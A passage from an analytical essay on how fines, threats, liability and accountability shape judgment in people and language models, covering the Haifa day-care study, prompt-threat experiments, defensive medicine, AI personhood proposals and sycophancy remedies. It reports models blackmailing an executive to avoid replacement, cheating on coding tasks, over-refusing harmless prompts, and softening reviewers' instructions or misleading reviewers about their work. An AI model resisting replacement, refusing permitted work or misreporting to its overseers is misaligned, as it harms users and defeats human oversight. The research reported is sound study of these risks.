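The squared penalty described earlier helps explain why the two might differ. Suppose an employer multiplies that penalty by *k*. A forecaster whose real belief is *q* and who reports *p* then expects to lose

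*k*(*p* − *q*)² + *kq*(1 − *q*).

She still does best by reporting *p* = *q*, whether *k* is 1 or 100. Raising the stakes gives her a stronger reason to improve *q* but no method for doing so. If she expects a panel to question her, she has to think of reasons she might be wrong. If she only cares more, she may spend the extra time collecting reasons she is right, and feel surer as a result.

More recent evidence suggests that importance doesn't always increase confidence. The hundredfold bonus in Nairobi barely changed it. Hoven, Brunner and colleagues (2022) report in *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* that the prospect of winning money makes people more confident in their answers and the prospect of losing it makes them less confident, even when the questions are about equally difficult.

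A threat could make an overconfident person look like a better judge without improving her judgment much. *Reducing cheap talk?*, which concerns people's judgments of their own memory, distinguishes calibration from resolution, the ability to tell one's right answers from one's wrong ones. Suppose an analyst makes ten forecasts, says she is 90% sure of each and gets seven right. If the threat of a fine leads her to say 70% each time, her calibration becomes perfect. But she still can't tell which three forecasts are wrong, so someone who has to act on a single forecast is hardly better off.

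### When a fine becomes a price

A sanction can also change how people see the conduct it punishes. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten day-care centers in Haifa where some parents picked up their children late and a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centers announced a fine of 10 shekels (under $3) for arriving more than 10 minutes late. The centers dropped the fine twelve weeks later. The table shows the average number of late arrivals per center each week.

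| Centers | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. The best-known explanation is that the fine displaced parents' moral reason for being on time. Before the fine, they had seen a teacher who waited as doing them a favor, which they shouldn't abuse. Once there was a fine, they felt entitled to be late as often as they liked, provided they paid. After it ended, they still saw the teacher's time as something for sale, now at no charge.

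Gneezy and Rustichini offer another explanation that doesn't involve moral feelings. The contract didn't say what would happen to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. From the small fine, they learned that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after the center dropped the fine. The data fit both accounts. A much larger fine would presumably have reduced lateness. People who imagine a day-care center introducing a fine generally say they would come late less often.

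In a related experiment, people received 60 shekels for taking part and then answered 50 questions from an intelligence test. Those who were promised an extra 0.10 shekels for each right answer did worse than those who were offered no extra pay. The tiny reward may have led them to see the task as a badly paid job rather than something they had agreed to do well.

Either mechanism could affect professional judgment, though a day-care center is only a loose comparison. Suppose an intelligence agency starts charging analysts a small fine for overstating their confidence. An analyst who used to regard overstatement as dishonest may come to see the fine as the cost of getting a minister's attention. If she had feared for her career, she may be relieved that the penalty is so small. A demand for reasons is less likely to have this effect, because she can't pay to avoid the panel's questions.

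### Tips and threats in a prompt

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has said that AI "models tend to do better if you threaten them". To test such claims, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, gave five models 198 doctoral-level science questions and 100 engineering questions. They added eight messages to the questions, including offers of a $1,000 or $1 trillion tip and threats to punch the model, report it to human resources or kick a puppy.

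None of these messages reliably improved accuracy. With 40 comparisons on each set of questions, chance should produce about two significant results. Meincke and colleagues found five on the science questions and ten on the engineering ones, so some messages affected some models, but the effects were mostly small, and they included both gains and losses in accuracy. The largest gain, nearly 10 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the engineering questions, came from a story about needing money for a mother's cancer treatment. The same story had no comparable effect on the other models.

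Accuracy on individual questions rose by as much as 36 percentage points or fell by as much as 35. Some large swings were bound to occur by chance, because each model answered each question only 25 times per message. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 answers to the same prompt will differ by at least 28 points about one time in 20, and the science questions alone allowed 7,920 comparisons with the plain prompt.

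One reason to expect little from threats is that a standard language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it writes, whatever the prompt. A threat can help only by changing what the model writes, for example by leading it to work through more steps before answering.

#### Motivation without better answers

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, examined whether short messages promising rewards, threatening penalties, offering encouragement or calling the task pointless change anything besides accuracy. They asked five models to rate, out of 100, how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, from explaining computer code to counting to a billion, and then added the messages.

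Promises and threats raised the models' ratings, and calling a task pointless lowered them. When choosing between two tasks, the models more often picked one that came with a $1,000 reward or a threat of punishment, and they avoided one that the prompt called futile. But rewards and threats didn't consistently improve the quality of the work, as graded by another model. A threatened loss of money made the answers longer and usually had a stronger effect than a promised gain, which resembles people's tendency to care more about losses than gains.

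Discouragement had a clearer effect, making answers shorter and worse. This can be explained without assuming that the model lost motivation. The message about futility said there was "no point in trying hard", and the model may have followed this as an instruction to do less.

Nahum and colleagues also found that models did better on tasks they had rated as more motivating, with correlations of 0.33 to 0.41. The kind of task could explain these correlations, because it accounted for most of the variation in the ratings. Models gave high ratings to programming tasks, which they do well, and low ratings to tedious ones such as counting to a billion. They also gave a high rating to volunteering at an animal shelter, which a language model can't do. The ratings may therefore partly reflect how people write about such tasks.

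Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The rewards and threats also came without an audience that would question the model's reasoning, so the studies tested stakes without accountability.

### Penalties applied in training

A low score in training needs no announcement to take effect. Suppose a model answers a certain kind of question confidently 80% of the time and cautiously 20% of the time. Its developers want it to be more cautious, so they give each confident answer a score of −1. In a simple version of the training algorithm, each scored answer changes the log-odds of a confident answer (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of a cautious one) as follows:

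new log-odds = old log-odds + score × (1 − *p*),

where *p* is the current probability of a confident answer. The first penalty reduces that probability from 80% to about 77%, the second to 72% and the third to 66%. Nothing in the calculation represents the model expecting the penalty or minding it. A fine, by contrast, influences a parent's decisions only if she knows about it and would rather not pay.

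Penalties in training can still work like prices in one respect. Suppose raters give confident answers 1 point more than cautious ones, even when the confident answers are wrong. A checker catches one in five of these errors and deducts 3 points. On average, a confident error then gains

1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 points

over a cautious answer, so training will make confident errors more common despite the penalty. The deduction would have to exceed 5 points to reverse this. No moral reason has been displaced here, but as in Haifa, the penalty is too small to discourage the conduct it punishes.

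If a model learns to recognize signs that someone will score its answers, a penalty works partly because the model anticipates it, as people do. That part of the effect may disappear when the signs are absent.

### Threats of shutdown and replacement

One message in the experiment by Meincke and colleagues looked like a forwarded email warning that the model would "need to be shut down and replaced" unless it answered correctly in all 100 trials. This threat sharply reduced the accuracy of both Gemini models on the engineering questions, because they often responded to the email instead of answering the question. The threat distracted the models, much as a large prize may distract a person.

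Models have reacted more strongly to threats they could do something about. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several developers in simulated companies where the models handled email and could act without approval. Some learned that they were about to be replaced and found compromising information about the executive responsible. Many of these models tried to blackmail him. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways to avoid replacement, so the results don't show how often models would do this in ordinary use.

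That experiment did not test whether a threat makes a model more accurate, because a better answer would not have saved the model. It does show a risk of using threats to improve accuracy. A person or model that can escape a penalty by influencing the evaluator can do that instead of improving its judgment.

Anthropic's 2026 research on emotion-like representations offers similar evidence. It identified patterns of internal activity in a Claude model that correspond to concepts such as desperation and calm. Artificially strengthening the desperation pattern made the model more likely to blackmail and to cheat on programming tasks. These patterns affect the model's behavior, but they don't establish that it feels anything. For judgment, the cheating is the worrying result, because searching desperately for an answer that passes is different from searching for the right one.

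### What a sanction needs in order to work

For a sanction to guide a judgment, the judge must foresee it, be moved by it, connect it to the quality of the judgment and be able to do better. A short calculation shows why all four matter. Suppose that by taking more care, the intelligence analyst can reduce her chance of error from *m*₀ to *m*₁. She expects a penalty with probability *c* if she is wrong and *f* if she is right, and the penalty matters to her by an amount *L*. Taking care then reduces her expected loss by

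(*m*₀ − *m*₁) × (*c* − *f*) × *L*.

If care reduces her chance of error from 30% to 20%, and she expects a $1,000 penalty after half of her errors and a tenth of her correct judgments, being careful is worth 0.1 × 0.4 × $1,000 = $40 to her. If her boss penalizes unwelcome conclusions whether they are right or wrong, *c* equals *f* and care is worth nothing, however large the penalty is. A larger penalty also doesn't help when *m*₀ equals *m*₁, as is roughly true for a Kenyan student who doesn't know how to approach the card problem.

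The values of *c* and *f* are the analyst's expectations, so a penalty she doesn't foresee can't affect her judgment beforehand. Enke and colleagues used a laboratory that never deceives participants so that students would believe the bonus was real, and about two-thirds of the students' later reports of the bonus were exactly right. A model offered a trillion dollars has no way to collect the money and usually no record that earlier promises were kept. An operator could make a sanction more credible by giving a model a real computing budget, reducing it after each error and showing the model the record. Training can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't foresee a reward or penalty.

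A sanction can affect a model even if the model has no feelings. In practice, we can test for an effect by checking whether mentioning the sanction changes the model's behavior. By that test, sanctions affected the task choices of the models studied by Nahum and colleagues, and may have strongly affected the models in Anthropic's simulations. The experiments on hard questions show that a threat can change a model's behavior without making its answers more accurate.

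It is easier to tie a reward or penalty to a model's judgment in training than in a prompt. Gneezy and Rustichini note that psychologists have found punishment works best when it is certain and immediate, and a training program can meet both conditions. But training often gives a single score to a whole answer. If a model takes nine sound steps and one bad one, the low score can make all ten less likely. In a prompt, the model may connect the incentive with something other than accuracy, as when Wang's hint about a promotion led models to treat the request as suspect.

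Even a well-aimed penalty can't teach a model a method it never tries. Many training algorithms compare each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same question. If all the answers are wrong and receive the same penalty, there is no better answer for the algorithm to make more likely. When a model can find the right answer but needs more steps, its operator can allow more reasoning without threatening it. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, more reasoning alone stopped two models from adopting users' wrong answers to puzzles.

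## Legal liability and defensive judgment

The economic case for legal liability is that whoever can prevent a harm should bear its cost. Suppose a doctor can remove a 1-in-1,000 risk of a $200,000 injury by rechecking a dose, which takes $30 of her time. The check prevents $200 of harm on average. If the patient bears the whole cost of an injury, the doctor saves $30 by skipping the check, but if she must pay for the injury, she saves $170 on average by doing it. If the check cost $300, she would do better to skip it and compensate the rare victim, which would also cost less in total.

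This works only if the doctor bears the costs of too much caution as well as too little. In medicine she often doesn't.

### A scan that costs more than it is worth

A patient sees a doctor about an ordinary headache. There is a 1-in-10,000 chance that he has a tumor that an examination would miss but a scan would catch, and catching it is worth $1 million. The scan is therefore worth $100 on average, but it costs $500.

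The patient's insurer pays the $500. If the doctor skips the scan and misses a tumor, she expects to lose $200,000 in higher premiums, lost working time and damage to her reputation. Ordering the scan saves her

$200,000 ÷ 10,000 = $20

on average and costs her nothing, so she orders it, at a net loss of $400 to everyone else. If she does this for 10,000 patients, their insurers spend $5 million to prevent one loss of $1 million. The family of a patient with a missed tumor knows whom to sue, while the $4 million of waste disappears into thousands of people's insurance premiums.

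In principle, a doctor usually owes damages only if her care fell below her profession's standard. But judges and juries apply that standard after they know about the tumor. And if most doctors order the scan to be safe, ordering it becomes the standard.

*Internal Medicine Residents and the Practice of Defensive Medicine* divides defensive medicine into assurance practices, such as unnecessary tests on low-risk patients, and avoidance practices, in which doctors try not to treat high-risk patients at all. It cites a study in which 28% of physicians' orders, and 13% of costs, were judged to be at least partly defensive. These estimates depend on someone's opinion about why a doctor ordered a test. A better method is to compare patients who differ only in whether they can sue.

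### Soldiers who could not sue

In the American military's health system, active-duty personnel could not sue for malpractice when military doctors treated them on a base. They could sue if treated at a civilian hospital, and their dependents and military retirees could sue in either place. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these rules to estimate how doctors treat patients who cannot sue. Their data covered nearly 12 million people between 2003 and 2013, and they focused on hospital inpatients.

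Military and civilian hospitals differ in ways besides whether soldiers can sue, so Frakes and Gruber measured the gap between the two kinds of hospital for patients who could always sue and subtracted it from the gap for soldiers. Suppose, using invented figures, that a soldier's care costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base, while a dependent's costs $9,500 and $10,000. Then $500 of the soldiers' $1,000 gap comes from the hospitals, and the other $500, or 5% of the off-base cost, comes from the soldiers' inability to sue. Frakes and Gruber also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and soldiers had to move to civilian ones, where they could sue.

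Both methods gave about the same answer. When patients could not sue, spending was about 5% lower and diagnostic testing was 22% lower, according to NBER's research summary *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018). Frakes and Gruber found no sign that these patients fared worse on measures such as deaths and hospital readmissions.

The threat of a lawsuit changed doctors' judgments, mostly about whether they had looked hard enough, and the researchers could detect no benefit from the extra looking. There may still have been one, because soldiers are healthier than most people, so tests on them seldom find anything, and a small rise in rare deaths would be hard to see. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence "suggestive". Military doctors are also more likely to be on a salary, whereas a doctor paid for each test might order many of them with or without the threat of a lawsuit.

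The 5% figure is also evidence against larger claims about lawsuits. In the interview *Defensive Medicine is Real and Raises Health Care Costs*, the researchers concluded that defensive medicine exists but has a limited effect on American health spending.

### Drugs that are not yet on the market

People can judge defensively even when nobody threatens to sue them. *Accountability amplifies the status quo effect when change creates victims* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1994) describes an experiment in which people judged whether a drug was acceptable for the American market. The experiment varied the drug's risks and benefits, whether it was already on sale, and whether the subjects felt accountable for their decisions.

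The subjects were especially unwilling to accept risk when a drug was not yet on sale and they felt accountable. Whether the drug is already on sale shouldn't matter. If it would save 1,000 lives a year and its side effects would kill 100 people, approving it saves 900 lives on balance, and withdrawing it later loses the same 900. Accountable subjects were also especially likely to put off the decision or pass it to someone else when a new drug had moderate or high risk, even though it would save many more people than it killed.

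Their reasoning was also more integratively complex. That was usually a good sign in Tetlock's other work, but here it accompanied delay, since people who see more sides of a question have more reasons to ask for another study.

Tetlock and Boettger explain the result by people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains and decision-makers' desire to avoid blame, which reinforce each other. The families of 100 people killed by a new drug can blame the official who approved it, while nobody can identify the 1,000 people who died for lack of it. This behavior differs from escalation of commitment, in which people defend a choice they have already made, because these subjects had not yet made a choice and were trying to avoid having to answer for one.

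The people who hesitated over the new drug may not have been wrong. Tetlock and Boettger caution that a choice that looks irrational within one ethical or political framework can be reasonable within another. Someone who believes that killing is worse than letting die, for example, has a principled reason to hesitate. But that belief doesn't explain why accountability should make people hesitate more, unless it reminds them of a principle they already hold.

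### Who pays when an AI causes harm

Liability for an AI system's mistake could fall on the developer that trained the model, the business that deployed it, or the system itself. A penalty would affect the model's judgment through a different mechanism in each case.

A developer that loses a lawsuit can tell raters to mark down answers about drug doses, add examples of cautious replies to the training data, or put a filter between the model and its users. Somebody at the company must first decide what the lawsuit means. Any retraining then steers the model away from certain kinds of answers without giving it the information that a patient was hurt. If the raters' new rule is crude, the model will withhold the dose from a nurse as readily as from a frightened parent.

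A business that uses a model usually can't retrain it, but it can rewrite the standing instructions, restrict what the system may do, or have an employee check its answers. Air Canada was in this position in 2024, when a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages because its website's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A company can respond to such a ruling by making the chatbot quote the official policy, or by removing the chatbot. Warning the model that someone may sue is less promising, since a reminder of possible outside review made no difference in So and Imas's experiment.

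The AI system has no money today, so if a court fined it, its owner would have to pay, and the penalty would take one of the two routes above.

Legal liability affects a model only through the company responsible for it, so the model's caution depends on the company's costs and only indirectly on the harm. For example, a health answer might be worth $50 to the user and earn the company $5, while a harmful answer might do $100,000 of damage.

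| Who decides | Gain from answering | Loss if the answer does harm | Best to answer when the risk is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts everybody's gains and losses | $50 | $100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| A company that pays for all the harm | $5 | $100,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| A company that pays for 1% of the harm, because few victims sue | $5 | $1,000 | 1 in 200 |

The company that pays for all the harm its model causes makes the model refuse too many requests, because it bears the full loss from a harmful answer but only a tenth of the loss from a needless refusal. Doctors order too many scans for the same reason. The company that victims rarely sue takes ten times more risk than it should. Stricter liability would improve the second company's model but not the first's.

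### Are refusals the AI form of defensive medicine?

Both kinds of defensive medicine have counterparts in AI. A model that tells every user with a cough to consult a professional shows behavior similar to assurance, and one that refuses to discuss medication shows behavior similar to avoidance. Establishing that the cause is also the same would require evidence that fear of blame led a company to train the model this way.

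Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and gave it to models from several developers. Their results, published in 2025, show that excessive refusal exists. Models that refused more of the truly harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9. This is what would happen if developers made models safer mostly by making them more likely to refuse, without making them better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. An agency that punishes its analysts for misses similarly shifts them toward false alarms.

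A company that cares about both harmful answers and needless refusals can reduce one without increasing the other much, if it pays for the work. In 2025, Anthropic tested filters meant to stop users from tricking a model into helping with dangerous weapons. An early version blocked far too many innocent requests. A later one cut the share of successful tricks from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

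Hedging can also be right. OpenAI reported in 2025 that, on a set of short factual questions, its older model o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, was right 24% of the time and was wrong 75% of the time. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, was right 22% of the time and was wrong 26% of the time. The newer model was better at declining questions it would have gotten wrong, reducing errors by 49 points while losing about two points of accuracy, so a higher refusal rate alone doesn't show that a model is more defensive.

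When a client hinted at a job offer in Wang's audit experiment, the models referred most cases to someone more senior. This was probably good judgment rather than defensiveness, because a junior auditor should report a job offer from a client in the middle of a dispute. Frequent referral of routine cases would look defensive, but the models referred few of those.

None of these measurements compares models whose makers face lawsuits with similar models whose makers don't, so there is no AI equivalent of the military study. Companies also have reasons for caution unrelated to lawsuits, including bad publicity and a wish not to hurt anyone. But they have a reason to be less cautious that doctors lack, because a user who gets a useless answer can switch to a competitor, while a patient seldom leaves a doctor for ordering a scan that insurance covers. Some refusals fit the pattern of defensive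 practice, but the evidence doesn't show how much of this caution the law has caused.

### Giving the AI something to lose

Some legal scholars want to let AI systems hold assets and be liable for their own actions, instead of making a company liable for them. The most developed argument is about systems much more capable than today's. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) consider AI that can pursue long-term plans in the world at least as well as people can, and whose goals differ somewhat from its owner's. They stress that such a system need not be conscious.

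Under current law, an AI system is property. If its goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the owner has a strong reason to switch it off or reprogram it. The system then has a reason to resist, since either would stop it from achieving its goals, and the owner has a reason to act first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

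Some argue that threats of punishment won't help with AI systems. Suppose a system expects a 95% chance of being shut down even if it behaves perfectly. Threatening it with certain shutdown for misconduct raises that chance by only five points, so the threat gives it little reason to behave. Penalties work on people partly because good conduct lets them keep something they would otherwise lose.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore give such systems three rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, to own property and to sue for wrongs done to them. A simple game shows how this might work. Each side gets 3 points if both stay peaceful and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 4 and the victim 0. Attacking is then always better, by 4 to 3 against a peaceful opponent and 1 to 0 against a hostile one. If enforceable contracts let the two sides trade, each gets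 2 more points as long as both stay peaceful. Staying peaceful with a peaceful opponent is then worth 5 points, more than the 4 from attacking.

But attacking is still the better reply to an attack, so in this game trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Trade also requires each side to have something the other wants. Salib and Goldstein expect human work to keep some value for longer than many people think, and they accept that conflict could break out in other ways. They think a mere promise not to shut systems down would do less to prevent conflict, because people couldn't credibly commit to keeping it as the systems grew more powerful.

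An AI system that owned property could pay damages, and Salib and Goldstein regard basic rights such as property ownership as a precondition for imposing any enforceable duties on such systems. This is a good answer to the objection that a fine on an AI system means nothing. If a system used its own computing budget to pursue its goals and lost some of it after each harmful error, it would have a real stake in avoiding those errors, and the other conditions for an effective sanction might hold too.

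An AI system with its own assets would also have the doctor's incentives. If courts took its budget for harmful advice and nobody charged it for useless refusals, the system would do best to refuse whenever there was a risk. Giving an AI system assets solves the problem of who can pay, but it doesn't correct a liability rule that penalizes only visible errors. It might make matters worse by removing a company that loses customers when its model is unhelpful.

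### Punishing the machine

Criminal punishment is a separate proposal with a more immediate motive. In 2015 the Swiss police seized Random Darknet Shopper, a program that an art project had given $100 in bitcoin a week to spend at an online market. It had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, and its makers could have expected something of the kind. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) ask what should happen if a program built to buy supplies for college dormitories did the same thing and nobody could have foreseen it. They call it a "Hard AI Crime" when a machine does what would be a crime for a person and no identifiable person is to blame.

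Abbott and Sarch make the strongest case they can for punishing AI. Courts already convict corporations, which have no minds of their own, when harm comes from defective procedures rather than from one guilty employee. Convicting an AI would show victims that the state takes the wrong done to them seriously. It could also deter future harm. Abbott and Sarch concede that AI systems as then designed would not respond to the threat of punishment, but destroying a system would cost its developers, owners or users money, so they would take more care with the next one.

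Language models have weakened that concession since 2019, because some change their behavior when a prompt mentions a penalty. But the argument still relies on deterring people, and a court can hold them liable without convicting their software. Abbott and Sarch come close to this conclusion and ultimately reject punishing AI. They think it would encourage people to treat machines as human, and they worry about "rights creep", in which an entity given legal status so that it can bear duties slowly acquires rights as well, as corporations did.

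Instead they suggest naming a Responsible Person for each system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier. Otherwise it would be the owner, then the developer if there is no owner, and then the user if no developer can be found. This person would have a legal duty to supervise the system and could face penalties for neglecting that duty. Where no such person exists, a fund financed by a small tax on AI could compensate victims, much as an American program compensates people injured by vaccines. An advantage of this arrangement is that the Responsible Person can understand a penalty before it is imposed. It would still encourage defensive judgment if the duty covered only harm the system caused and not help it failed to give.

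### A defendant without a face

The main objection to making AI systems liable is that doing so would shield the people behind them from liability. Suppose a company sets up an AI medical adviser as a legal person, gives it $10,000 of computing credit and collects the fees it earns. The adviser causes $1 million of harm. If only the adviser is liable, the victim gets $10,000, and the company's incentive to train the adviser well is a hundredth of what it should be.

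At a meeting on AI organized by the Pontifical Academy for Life on October 30, 2026, Pope Leo XIV argued that machines are tools and not persons. He said that giving them rights or legal personality could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm facing "an entity without a face" (*Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, 2026, official Italian text). He also asked for institutions that could enforce the ethical principles already agreed. *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes his call for "independent oversight and clear mechanisms of accountability", with remedies for harm.

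This objection is decisive against replacing the company's liability with the machine's, but weaker against holding both liable. Salib and Goldstein welcome laws that hold people responsible for misusing AI, but expect such laws to fail once systems operate without human supervision. Lawmakers could also require an AI person to carry insurance or a minimum amount of capital, and courts can already hold owners liable when they leave a company nearly empty to escape its debts. Corporate law has long needed such measures, and owners still find ways around them, which is a reason to keep a human or a solvent company liable for as long as one can be found.

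### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have so far put liability on people and companies. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software, including AI systems, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A person injured by a defective product must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof too difficult, a court can presume the defect or the link. While a manufacturer still controls the product, it can also be liable for defects that arise after the sale through updates or the system's own learning.

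The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad investment advice, or time wasted by a chatbot's refusal to help.

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier for victims to sue over harm from AI systems in cases where they must prove fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault. The European Parliament had gone further in 2017, when it asked the Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots. More than 150 experts signed a letter against the idea, as Abbott and Sarch recount.

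Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and features of the natural environment. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and stop them from owning property, which would block the arrangement that Salib and Goldstein propose. In California, since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

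When the European rules take effect, researchers could run a study similar to the military one. They could ask a model the same harmless medical questions in Europe and elsewhere, before and after companies release products under the new directive, and see whether refusals rise more in Europe. The comparison would fail if developers responded to the rules by making one cautious model for the whole world.

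## Ways to keep an AI model from judging by its evaluator's views

A company liable for its model's mistakes still needs a way to improve the model's judgment. Research on people suggests hiding the audience's views, getting people to think before they commit themselves, and rewarding accuracy. Developers can sometimes apply these methods more completely than employers can. For example, a developer can start a fresh copy of a model that has never seen the evaluator's opinion, while an employer can't make an analyst forget what her boss thinks.

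### Hiding the user's opinion

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tried this on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes. Every prompt included both people's accounts in full. The researchers changed only the order of the accounts and which one was labeled "my side". Two models, GPT-4.1 and the small Qwen2.5-7B, had to choose a side.

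Both models favored whoever was labeled as the user. For GPT-4.1, the label raised the log-odds of siding with a person by 9.34 on average. With a shift that large, a model that would otherwise be evenly split sides with someone about 99% of the time if they are the user and 1% of the time if they aren't. Qwen's shift was larger, at 16.1.

Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user, with an average shift of 5.94. Telling it to ignore who the user was, or to estimate what it would say if it didn't know, reduced its original bias toward the user but didn't remove it. Qwen remained strongly biased regardless of the instruction.

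Christian and Mazor then showed each model the verdict of a fresh copy that saw the two people identified only by labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced the bias far more than any instruction. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favored the user and 76% when it didn't. Christian and Mazor take this as evidence that models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But GPT-4.1 could still see who the user was, so it may have combined its own biased judgment with the copy's. Whichever explanation is right, an operator can avoid the bias by sending the copy's verdict straight to the user.

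The evaluator's views have to be completely hidden from the model. In a related experiment on decisions such as whether to approve a loan, models first saw the applicant's race and gender, then a version without them, and had to judge only the second. They no longer measurably favored any group, but their answers were further from those of a copy that had never seen the race and gender than when they had received no special instructions. For GPT-4.1, the average distance in log-odds was 7.25 with the instructions and 3.85 without them.

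Models were also bad at keeping the user's opinion out of their own judgments. In the disputes, they rarely consulted a fresh copy of themselves without prompting, and when they did, they often gave it too little information. A developer would probably need a separate program to remove the user's opinion, and somebody would have to decide what counts as opinion. That was easy in this experiment because both sides had told their story. It would be harder if a woman gave only her side of a quarrel with her sister, because her opinion would already be mixed into the facts.

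Developers can also apply the same idea in training. In 2025 Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to give the same answer to a prompt with irrelevant cues, such as a user's opinion, as it gave without them, and the model became less sycophantic. The training target is the model's own answer to the prompt without the cues, so the method doesn't need raters but can't correct that answer if it is wrong.

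Users can help by asking a question without saying what they think the answer is, as Yang and colleagues recommend. A 2026 study by Dubois and colleagues, cited by Bhalla and Gligorić, found that models are considerably more sycophantic when users make statements than when they ask questions.

Getting the model to judge first offers less protection if the user then reveals an opinion. Yang and colleagues tested models that had all answered first. In 2,453 conversations, the model ended up adopting the user's answer, and in 84% of those it switched right after the first push. The early answer is still useful as a record, because a user who sees that the model changes its answer without new evidence has a reason to distrust the second one.

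### Asking for objections before a verdict

People can look for objections to a position before they take it, and a prompt can require a model to do the same. Bhalla and Gligorić tested a version of this in their April 2026 study. Besides the Reddit quarrels and the debate questions, they used a third dataset, in which the six models had to choose the better of two answers to each of 500 open-ended questions.

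The user's suggestion had its largest effect on the third dataset. Mistral Large 3 had an average score of 1.35, so it chose an answer about 22 times as often when the user suggested it was better as when the user suggested it wasn't. Claude Opus 4.6, the least affected model, averaged 0.25, which corresponds to about 1.8 times as often. In training, developers increasingly use models instead of people to choose the better of two answers, and a hint about which answer someone prefers could bias those choices.

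Bhalla and Gligorić tried two remedies, starting with the debate questions. One was simply to tell the models not to be sycophantic and not to let the user's premise influence the answer. This helped some models but made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic and pushed Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user. The instruction helped least when the user sounded certain, which is when models were most sycophantic.

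The other remedy made the model write out five steps before answering:

1. Identify what the user's comment suggests.
2. Consider what the answer would be if the user had suggested the opposite.
3. Work out the answer from general knowledge.
4. State the answer it would give if it ignored the comment.
5. Weigh both possibilities and give a final answer.

The prompt included ten worked examples. The table shows the results on the debate questions when the user sounded certain. The last column gives how often the model answered yes when the user suggested yes, relative to how often it answered yes when the user suggested no.

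| Model | Score with the five steps | Ratio of yes answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.09 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.37 | 2.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.37 | 0.4 |

Four of the six models ended up close to 0, and Claude Opus's score fell from 1.40. Gemma still followed the user, and Haiku still went against them.

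The models became less sycophantic without giving the same answer to every question. Claude Sonnet, for instance, answered yes to 58.5% of the questions when the user sounded unsure. It also still responded to real evidence when the researchers supplied it. The worked examples came from the debate questions, yet they reduced sycophancy on the other two datasets for most models. On the paired answers, however, Haiku overcorrected again, and Gemma became more sycophantic when the user sounded moderately sure.

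The comparison between the two remedies is not quite fair, because models given the plain instruction had to answer immediately with a single word, while the others could write out their reasoning. Ordinary reasoning of the same length might have worked nearly as well.

A score of 0 means that the direction of the user's suggestion no longer affects the model's answers, but the model may still answer differently than it would have without any suggestion. In Christian and Mazor's experiment, asking models to imagine not knowing race and gender made their answers less biased overall but moved them further from the answers of a copy that had not been given this information. The five steps might have a similar side effect, which Bhalla and Gligorić could check by adding a version of each question with no comment from the user.

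### Reviewers and opponents

A fresh copy of the model can also review an answer that another copy wrote. The reviewer has not committed to the answer, so this avoids one of the conditions under which people become defensive. According to Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a model that reviews work critically, and is told not to trust existing descriptions of it, gives a reasonable picture of the work in fairly simple cases.

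According to the same post, models that started their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to much softer reviews. Some models also wrote reports that convinced reviewers of achievements the models hadn't made, occasionally even when the reviewer had been told to look for that kind of cheating. An operator who wants an independent review should write the reviewer's prompt and show the reviewer the work itself. Auditors have an equivalent rule that companies shouldn't write their own auditor's instructions.

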